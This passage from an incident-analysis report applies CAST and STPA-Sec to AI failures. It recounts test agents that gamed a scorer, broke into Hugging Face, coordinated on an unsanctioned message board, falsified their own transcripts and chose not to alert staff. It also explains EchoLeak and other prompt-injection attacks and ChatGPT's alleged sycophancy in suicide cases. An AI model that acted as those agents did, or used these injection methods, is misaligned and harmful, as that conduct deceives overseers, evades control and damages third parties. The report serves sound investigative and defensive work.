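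The decision of June 27 deserves the most attention, and OpenAI's account gives no reason for it. Suspicious network activity may have looked normal to the responders in a test meant to make agents hack things. They may also have thought the activity was harmless because it was internal. An investigator would ask them for their reasons and what they wrote to their managers. Some staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May and others in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's significance in early July. Those leaders therefore had to judge the July 5 alert as a break-in to one service, and OpenAI repaired it as one.

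Feedback from the agents was missing too. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking and found between three and six, none of which did. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI could give agents a tool for reporting problems to staff, but METR's finding suggests that few would have used it, since the agents did not look for another way to report the hacking.

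### An unplanned channel

A diagram drawn before the test would have shown thousands of agents at the bottom, each connected to its own target and to OpenAI but not to one another. CAST can represent communication between controllers, but an analyst who works from the design will draw only the intended channels.

Agents first used the board to ask for help and soon used it to issue commands. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared projects. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when none came. In effect, the agents had formed a second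 control structure beneath OpenAI's that included no people.

Analysts should therefore list everything that two or more agents can both write to and read, whatever its purpose, and treat each item as a possible channel. For each channel the agents used, analysts can then ask what passed through it and who could have closed it. At OpenAI, the agent that started the board also used it to tell a newcomer, mistakenly, that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags.

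The channel also made stopping a single agent less effective. The founder had handed its notes to that newcomer, which had the same task and a larger budget, so the work would have continued if OpenAI had stopped the founder. Repairing the service also had a limited effect. The internal model was partly trained while the earlier board existed, so its agents may have learned to look for one. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. Comparing the model with a version trained before May would help separate these explanations.

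### A conflict created by the scoring

Agents in ExploitGym were instructed to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited that way, so an agent given one of those targets could not both obey the instructions and try for a passing score.

This conflict alone does not explain an attack on another company. Within four hours, the agents had found a cheat that let them work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team. They would have passed if they had submitted those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by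 cheating. They spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

A scorer that actually checked the transcripts would not have helped, since the agents already acted as if there were one. OpenAI would do better to remove the impossible tasks or give credit for showing that a task is impossible. Giving such credit might lead agents to give up on hard tasks too early. Mixing in tasks that staff know to be solvable would show how often this happens.

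The notes in May also began after agents were given impossible tasks. In one training run, an agent could not access a file it needed and left a message asking others to upload it. An investigator using CAST would ask who was supposed to check, before each run, that the tasks could be done.

### What METR could and could not examine

METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and nearly all the messages on the main board. It could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and see how other agents reacted. The earlier cases had less direct evidence of what an agent had received and written before it acted.

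The first batches of records were misleadingly incomplete. OpenAI initially supplied about 280 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled messages about the attack, looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them, and found that most were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and provided every transcript it could find that mentioned the board. METR tested this set with 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely source of six more. Any investigator who depends on a company to select the records could run the same test.

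Only the larger set revealed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found this in at least 96 of them, about 7%. The cases it noticed were all small, obvious experiments, but skillful falsification would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the origin of the behavior in training, and OpenAI's own response. It also excluded everything after July 13, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR spoke with nine researchers, but those conversations were about the agents and the data. METR therefore learned a lot about the bottom of the control structure but very little about the top, where CAST analysts look for systemic causes. The reverse was true of GPT-4o's flattery.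 Journalists had interviewed staff about the launch, but nobody outside OpenAI had seen the training data.

METR could not run the internal model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. As a result, no one can test whether the same agents would have behaved differently with solvable tasks, though the restriction may be a sensible precaution.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that it has disclosed any important redactions and stands by its conclusions. It acknowledges that it made some wording and editing decisions partly because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

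### How METR inferred motives

METR took the 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour for recruitment and had AI analysts label the reasons in their written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
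| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When METR's analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. In July, The Decoder had reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents were trying to steal solutions. METR's result mainly corrects the emphasis of that report, and METR considers the two motives hard to tell apart. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would have removed only part of what motivated the agents.

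The agents wrote this reasoning before they knew how the attack would turn out, so it is better evidence than the apologies that Lemkin and Crane received afterwards. It also fits what the agents did, since some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer.

The labels are less reliable. METR did not have time to check them closely, and the analysts were mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately described malicious code in innocent terms. A future investigation could give the same transcripts to another developer's model and have people check a random sample of the labels.

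### Three kinds of cause and the records they need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published a year before the incident, sorts causes into three domains and matches them to records. System factors come from how developers built the agent and are the same wherever it runs. Contextual factors are specific to the situation. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent took in information, understood it, chose an action or carried it out.

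| Domain | Examples | Activity logs | System documentation and access | Tool information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning method, system prompt, software around the model | System prompts, logs of the surrounding software | Change logs, design documents, code | Not needed |
| Contextual | Unclear task, excessive tool access, false or malicious web page | User's requests, outside information the agent received | Settings and model access, to rerun the case | Version, available actions, state, errors |
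| Cognitive | Overlooked warning, misread request | Reasoning, responses, actions | Settings and model access, to rerun the case | Not needed |

The framework separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators. A report can contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and a description of its tools. The company should keep the complete logs, a history of changes and details of the tools' state, and it should have a secure way for investigators to rerun the system. Keeping records longer costs more and increases the risk to privacy, so the paper suggests a default period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation or the agent's work is especially risky.

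Under the framework, the training that overlapped with the earlier board would be a system factor in the July incident, the impossible tasks a contextual factor, and the belief about the scorer a cognitive error. METR had good records for the tasks and the belief. To examine the training overlap, it would have needed the training history, which was outside its scope. The published report also omits some of what OpenAI told METR about the model's training.

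The paper describes causes as a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error and then to the incident. An investigator using this chain would ask detailed questions about the agent that CAST has no ready-made categories for, such as whether an agent that attacked Hugging Face overlooked the limits of its task, misunderstood them, or understood them and continued. Agents may differ, but METR found many that understood. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so clearer instructions would have done little to stop it.

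An analyst using CAST would ask why the on-call staff let the June run continue, who could have overruled them, and why Hugging Face had to discover the attack for itself. The chain has no obvious place for these questions. It borrows from aviation methods that include management, but the system factors it lists are all properties of the agent and its training. Its records would show what the agent did after the staff's decision, but not why they made it. To learn that, an investigator needs the alerts, the messages between responders and managers, the approval to resume testing on July 7, and interviews with the people involved. The two methods work well together if the analyst uses the chain to examine the agent and CAST to examine everything around it.

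According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. These investigations or reviews would cover the agents' motives and how they arose, but a CAST analysis would also need access to the company's managers.

### Records that agents cannot alter

Since some agents falsified their transcripts, investigators also need records they can trust. *AUDITA*, the August 2026 proposal for certified records, would require every agent to sign each message and cite the earlier messages it is acting on. Software would then seal the messages in a log where anyone could detect later changes. The agents on OpenAI's board invented a simple form of this. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing messages, although one agent acted on a signed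 message without checking the signature.

*AUDITA* also calculates degrees of responsibility. If two commands would each have been enough to cause a loss, each gets 1/2. If any of 700 agents could have done the damage alone, each would get 1/700. Because the method counts omissions, a supervisor who had a duty to halt the run could get 1 if a halt would have prevented the loss. This rightly directs attention to the supervisor, but a CAST analysis would still have to explain why the supervisor did not act.

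The method's guarantees depend on agents influencing one another only through the recorded channel. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have any channel, so a log of their authorized messages would have been empty. METR could reconstruct what they did because OpenAI had saved the contents of a service that nobody had thought of as a message channel.

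## Hostile users and injected instructions, from security research

Nobody intended most of the losses so far. But some people do want an AI system to misbehave, and an analyst has to include them in the analysis without treating them as the whole explanation. The accounts of Tay and EchoLeak below are reconstructions, not published CAST analyses.

### A chatbot that strangers could teach

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that imitated a young American woman. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. A spokesperson blamed a "coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day, Microsoft research executive Peter Lee apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He also admitted that Microsoft had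 made "a critical oversight" and took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

The attack explains why the posts appeared that week, but not why strangers could influence what Tay told everyone else. Tay's website advertised that influence, promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. If that was true, Microsoft had given the public part of the job that a training team normally does. A CAST analyst would ask who decided to run this experiment in public, whether anyone reviewed what Tay had learned before it posted, and who was watching the account. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, so the analyst would also ask which ones.

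Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reports a common belief that Tay would repeat a phrase on request and then learn it. Microsoft could have removed the repeat function if Tay only repeated phrases, but if Tay also learned them, Microsoft needed a check between what strangers taught Tay and what Tay said to others.

### Security as a control problem

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Leveson presented in 2013, extends STPA to security. The analyst follows the same steps as in STPA and considers deliberate actions only at the end, among the possible causes of an unsafe command. An attack is therefore one more condition under which the constraints must hold, like a power cut or a broken sensor. A controller that acts on a false reading will give the wrong command whether the sensor failed or somebody tampered with it.

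The order matters because defenders can change their own system but usually know little about who will attack it. The intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 were another company's test agents, which few defenders would have listed as likely attackers. Hugging Face's systems needed the same protection against them as against criminals.

STPA-Sec can miss routes for stolen data because its control structure shows commands and feedback, while a leak may use a connection unrelated to either. SINTEF (2019), a Norwegian research organization, combined STPA with a map of data flows and identified elements, such as a mobile network connection, that analysts could easily have overlooked because they were not directly linked to control. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* makes a similar change to the method. An investigator of a leak should draw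 two diagrams, one of who controls what and one of where the data can go.

### Hostile users and hostile text

A hostile user has the operator's permission to instruct the model but wants something the operator did not intend. For example, a guest might ask the hotel chain's booking agent to cancel a stranger's reservation. She belongs in the user's row of the control structure, along with honest guests. The analyst asks what her access allows and whether the operator could detect and stop the misuse. Requiring the confirmation code for each cancellation would stop her, however persuasive she was.

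Injected content comes from someone with no authority over the model. Suppose a hotel employee asks the agent to find a tour group's arrival time in an email, and the email also contains an instruction to cancel another group's rooms. The email should be feedback, but if the agent obeys the instruction, the email becomes a control action from someone who is not a controller in the diagram. Limiting the employee's rights would not help much, because the employee needs to cancel rooms as part of the job. The employee has done nothing wrong and may not notice anything.

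Security researchers call the hostile user's method a jailbreak when it gets around a model's safeguards, and they call the hostile email an indirect prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats them as fundamentally different problems, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. An operator who reads only that a model is "robust to attacks" could easily assume the wrong kind of attack.

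### Feedback that becomes a command

In an ordinary control loop, feedback can be false, but the controller doesn't treat it as an instruction. Holding a match to a thermostat's sensor can make the thermostat turn the heating off, but it doesn't change the target temperature. Stuxnet, which was malicious software, damaged centrifuges in a comparable way. In Young and Leveson's account, the control system commanded the centrifuges to speed up when they were already at full speed, because it registered a lower speed.

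With a language model, hostile feedback can change the goal as well. The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tools as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), with markers that developers put between them. Rijo (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem in *Explaining prompt injection* by writing that the sequence is undifferentiated and that nothing in it marks the developer's standing orders. But the markers are part of the same input, and the model has only learned to treat them as boundaries. The separation that the diagram shows as two arrows is probabilistic inside the model.

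stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes the general weakness, called injection, as a failure by software to verify its assumptions about what is data and what is control. Injection is an old problem in databases, which have long had a good remedy. Database commands follow a strict grammar, so software can keep a customer's name from being read as a command. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that ordinary language has no such structure to check.

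An analyst can show the problem by drawing each source of outside text twice, once as feedback and once as a possible command, and noting who can write to it. Anyone can write to the hotel's inbox, so the analyst has to ask what would happen if a stranger ordered each action the agent can take. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives a short version of this test for data theft, which becomes a danger when one system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An operator who removes any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model obeys the text. The test does not cover destructive actions, because an agent can cancel rooms on a stranger's orders without having any way to send data out.

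### EchoLeak: four safeguards on one path

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw known as EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that would make Copilot pass confidential data out of the organization, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft says it fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, so EchoLeak is a near miss.

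The loss to avoid is the exposure of confidential data, and the hazard is that outside text can direct what Copilot does with internal files. The researchers said that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. The corresponding safety constraint is that text from outside an organization must not determine what happens to data the sender is not allowed to see. This constraint applies even without an attacker, since a carelessly worded newsletter could also violate it.

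Reddy and Gujral describe the safeguards along the path from the email to the internet. The assumptions and questions in this table are inferred from their account:

| Safeguard | Channel | Assumption that did not hold | Question for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for injected instructions | From outside email to the model | The filter can recognize a hostile instruction by its wording | How many did the filter miss in tests, and who knew? |
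| Employee's access rights | From internal files to the model | Whatever the employee may read, Copilot may safely use | Who decided that strangers' emails and confidential files could reach the model together? |
| Filter for outside links | From the model to the employee's screen | The filter recognizes every form a link can take | Who kept the filter in step with what the screen could display? |
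| Browser rule on outside content | From the screen to the internet | Approved services do not pass data on | Did the owners of those services know that Copilot relied on them? |

The access rights worked as Microsoft had designed them. They checked that the employee could read a file, but not whose text had caused Copilot to fetch it. The employee also received no useful feedback, because Copilot's answer hid the email's influence.

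Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points but failed because AI is "so unpredictable" and there is so much to defend (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). This explanation fits the model but not the link filter or the browser rule, which were ordinary software. A better explanation, also from Gruss, is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". The later safeguards therefore mattered a great deal, but each covered only its own part of the path.

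It is not known whether anyone at Microsoft was responsible for the whole path, but the slow repair suggests that nobody was. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and needed about five months in total. According to Gruss, some of that time was spent finding the right teams and explaining the flaw to them. An investigator would want to know which teams these were and which of them could have switched off the risky function in the meantime. The flaw was also less new than the delay implies. Willison had already seen similar data thefts in a dozen products, and someone at Microsoft could have tried those on Copilot.

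GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists the flaw as affecting only a hosted service, so only Microsoft could repair it. Customers could use Microsoft's settings to keep Copilot away from external or sensitive emails, but SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* warns that these settings may make Copilot less useful.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal documents and limiting access according to the source of each text. They suggest putting labels around outside text and instructing the model never to obey commands between them. This may help, but the model will probably, not certainly, follow that instruction. A rule in the surrounding software that withholds confidential files whenever a stranger's email is present would be much stronger, but it would also stop Copilot from comparing a client's email with the client's contract, which is the kind of work people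 buy it for. In 2026, Microsoft published an advisory about another Copilot leak, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. An investigator should check whether that leak used any of the same channels.

### How often injected instructions succeed

The security company Gray Swan measured this in a large public competition that it ran with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Contestants could write text in one place that an agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. To succeed, they had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the attempt also failed if the agent's final reply revealed the action. Software checked the actions, and a language model judged the replies.

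The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. The rate per attempt makes Opus 4.5 look safer than it was, because contestants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results.

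Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates also include failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. Most of the models ran without the written reasoning that many agents now use.

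Newer models resist much better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers given 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time. In November 2026, however, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how much such figures depend on the attacker. They built a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The goals were harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. This tests whether a model obeys untrusted text, separately from whether it recognizes harm. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model held out:

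| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

DeepMind had switched off the additional defenses that surround its Gemini models, so these are not rates for its products. They do show that a perfect score against one attacker is weak evidence of security against another.

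The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in a system with a graphical interface and no extra safeguards. An operator who had read the coding result and then let the model operate a screen would have had a badly wrong process model. After an incident, an investigator should therefore ask which figure the operator relied on and what it measured.

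Attacks can also keep an agent from completing the user's task, even when they rarely succeed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for indirect injection, Claude Haiku 4.5 often did neither what the attacker wanted nor what the user had asked. The attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time, but the share of users' tasks it completed fell from 75% without attacks to 53% with them.

### What the attacker's intent adds

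Barroso observed that in root cause analysis, investigators tend to stop at a cause that is acceptable to blame. An attacker is more acceptable to blame than almost anyone, because the attacker did cause the loss and does not work for the company. But "a coordinated attack" is as incomplete an explanation as "operator error". Tay's users, for example, did not need a stolen password, because they were talking to a chatbot that Microsoft had invited them to teach.

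Treating an attack as just another condition also has a drawback, because attackers, unlike a corroded pipe, adapt and search for other weaknesses after engineers make a repair. A success rate of 0.5% might be tolerable for an accident that needs an unlucky email, but not when a stranger can send a thousand emails for almost nothing. Kurakin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attackers who adapted their text beat twelve defenses more than 90% of the time, although fixed attacks had hardly ever worked. An engineer who tests a repair only against the original attack repeats the mistake of those defenses' designers.

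Knowing an attacker's intent also helps an investigator decide where else to look. If the attacker wanted customer records, the investigator has to find out who now holds copies. The attacker may also have tried other companies, which would need a warning. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents in this way. An attacker who can direct an agent's actions may also direct its account of them, so the agent's final message deserves even less trust than the apologies that Lemkin and Crane received.

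STPA-Sec's order suits an investigation well because the analyst can establish which constraint nobody enforced without considering the attackers' intent, then consider intent when judging whether a repair will last. Microsoft intended to bring Tay back once it had fixed the vulnerability, but the people who had found it would probably have started looking for another on the day Tay returned.

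## Harm over long conversations, from chat logs and lawsuits

The lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide often lack a single event that investigators can work back from, such as a deleted database or an edited prompt, because the families allege that the harm built up over months of conversation. The most detailed record used here is the *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, which the law firm Edelson PC wrote for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. The lawyers quote many of his chats, but they chose the quotations to win a case, and their account remains a set of allegations. The analysis below is a reconstruction from the complaint, OpenAI's statements and press reports, not a published CAST analysis.

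### Seven months of messages

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for homework. By late fall he was telling it about loneliness and loss, and in December he mentioned suicide. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT then discussed methods with him, advised him against confiding in his mother, and kept the conversation going after he had reported several suicide attempts. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

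CAST analysts begin by listing the events shortly before a loss, which here would be mostly messages from the last night. ChatGPT allegedly gave some answers that night that no chatbot should give, so a reader of the list would probably recommend a filter to block them. The filter would be worth having, but the list would not explain how a boy who had asked about chemistry came to treat a chatbot as his main confidant. Starting the list earlier wouldn't help much, because it would add thousands of messages, most of which would look harmless, such as a homework question, a kind reply or an offer to keep talking.

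OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 court answer, the company wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that it also blamed other people's failure to respond to "his obvious signs of distress". If the signs were obvious, a CAST analyst would ask why ChatGPT, which received so many of them, had no way to respond except by writing another reply.

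The full chat logs would help test both accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. An investigator would look for each of the 100 referrals and read what ChatGPT wrote next.

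The conversations in the second case went on for longer. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, reportedly started using ChatGPT in October 2023, used it more heavily from late 2024, and died by suicide on July 25, 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1259* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and offered emotional affirmation. The database names the system as a version of GPT-4 Turbo with memory. But in a petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers write that eight cases, including his, involve the same version of ChatGPT. Over 21 months, he probably talked to several versions, so an investigator would need to know which one he was using in each conversation.

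### What OpenAI's systems flagged

OpenAI's moderation software estimates how likely a message or image is to concern self-harm. Edelson PC alleges that it checked everything in Raine's chats as he used ChatGPT, and flagged 377 messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The last photo he sent scored 0%, although it showed preparations for his death.

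The lawyers do not explain how they obtained the scores. OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside programmers, so the lawyers may have run the logs through it after his death. In that case, the figures show what the software could detect, not what anyone at OpenAI could have seen at the time. If OpenAI kept the original scores and their timestamps, those records would show whether it scored the messages during the conversations.

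If the scores are right, individual messages were enough to show the danger. A rule that reacted to any single score above 90% would have been triggered 23 times. The more basic gap is that neither side's public account names a person or team responsible for acting on the scores. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI could stop conversations and send them to human reviewers but chose not to for self-harm, even though ChatGPT automatically refused requests for the text of copyrighted books.

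OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, and that its software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that ChatGPT also could not alert relatives or mental health professionals. So the only visible response to a flag was more text, such as a crisis line number, which Raine could ignore.

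OpenAI had reasons to be cautious. Human review means that strangers read people's most private conversations, and some users might stop talking about suicide if they expected a visit from the police. Reviewers also couldn't attend to everyone who might be flagged. In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite OpenAI's figure of 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If software flagged one user in a thousand, reviewers would have 700,000 people to consider each week. The trend in a person's messages might help them choose which cases to take up.

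The trend is easy to miss in weekly figures because a rise from 2.5 flags a week to 20 over 17 weeks, though eightfold, takes growth of only 13% a week. It is even harder to see in the percentage of messages flagged. If a "chat" in the complaint means one message, and if December was about as busy as January, that percentage was roughly 1% at both the start and the end, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off.

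### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly mentions a crisis line when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

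This makes OpenAI's count of 100 referrals less reassuring, and the dates of the referrals more important than their number. OpenAI describes referrals to help and answers like those Raine's parents allege as parts of the same pattern, so ChatGPT could have referred him to help many times and still have given those answers.

Edelson PC also cites test results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o responded safely to requests for self-harm instructions in 100% of single-message tests, but in only 73.5% of tests that were conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages before releasing it. That would be a serious gap in the feedback to whoever approved the release. But the 26.5-point difference measures the effect of length only if both sets of tests were equally difficult in other ways.

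A controlled experiment outside mental health isolates the effect better. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and math into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When all the pieces came in one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so the loss came mainly from spreading the information over several messages.

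The models' best answers were only a little worse, but their results became much less consistent. They tended to make early assumptions about what the user wanted and keep building on them even after later messages had contradicted them. A chatbot that treats a user as philosophical rather than ill in the first week could make a similar mistake. But Laban's conversations were short and had correct answers, and the models are now old, so the 39% figure doesn't show how fast safeguards weaken over months.

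OpenAI has since begun to run evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which it announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By May, it reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It did not publish the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, most of the dangerous conversations would still not get a safe response.

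### How the hazard deepens

The loss is death or serious psychological harm. The hazard is better defined as a state than as an event such as "ChatGPT gives a suicidal person dangerous information". In this state, a vulnerable person relies more and more on a system that confirms their beliefs. The definition needs the vulnerability, the growing reliance and the confirmation, because many people rely on a chatbot without harm, and confirmation does little damage to someone who also hears other opinions.

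Two safety constraints follow. The chatbot must not strengthen a user's harmful beliefs as the user comes to rely on it. If the user's reliance and distress are both rising, someone who can reach the user outside the chat must find out in time to help.

The state deepens through a loop. A lonely user confides a dark belief, and the chatbot replies warmly and treats the belief as reasonable. The user feels understood, so he returns sooner and confides more. He then spends less time with people who might disagree, and more and more of the conversation takes the belief for granted, which influences the chatbot's next reply. The user and the chatbot are the two controllers in this loop. Each shapes the other's model of the world, and neither has to do anything unusual at any step.

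Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled such a loop mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user updates beliefs perfectly rationally after each reply, while the chatbot tends to favor what the user already believes. Even this ideal user could become confident of something false. This still happened when the chatbot could not invent facts, because it could choose which true ones to mention, and when the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering them. The loop can therefore occur without prior illness or irrationality, but the simulation does not measure how often that happens to real people.

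The best evidence from real conversations is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly, so their approval would be as misleading here as it was for GPT-4o. The researchers measured the potential for harm in conversations and did not track what happened to people afterwards.

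The more recent Habib case fits the loop better than Raine's does. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it used the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. No filter would flag the word "flourishing", and by the time the boy spoke openly of suicide, as the family also alleges, the relationship was well established.

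Memory makes the loop harder to break because a new conversation can continue where the last one stopped. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI turned memory on by default and that Raine never changed the setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that stored personal details can also increase inappropriate agreement. Shamblin's use reportedly intensified after OpenAI added memory, but the same release was designed to sound more human, so the timing doesn't show whether memory was the cause.

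The same stored information could have protected Raine. ChatGPT's memory allegedly recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The system used such details to personalize its replies, but nobody seems to have been responsible for using them to judge his safety. In May 2026, OpenAI described a separate store of "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. These notes improve the chatbot's process model. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so an analyst should ask whether a user can correct a false summary.

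### Drawing the state over time

The investigator can graph the state week by week, rather than list events, and mark where a controller could have changed it. The table below is a rough version for Raine. The first three columns come from the complaint, and the interventions are suggestions from this analysis. Each square represents one flagged message per week.

| Period | Flagged messages a week | Alleged state | Possible intervention |
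|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2024 | Not stated | Chats move from homework to private feelings | Product team leaves memory off unless the user asks for it |
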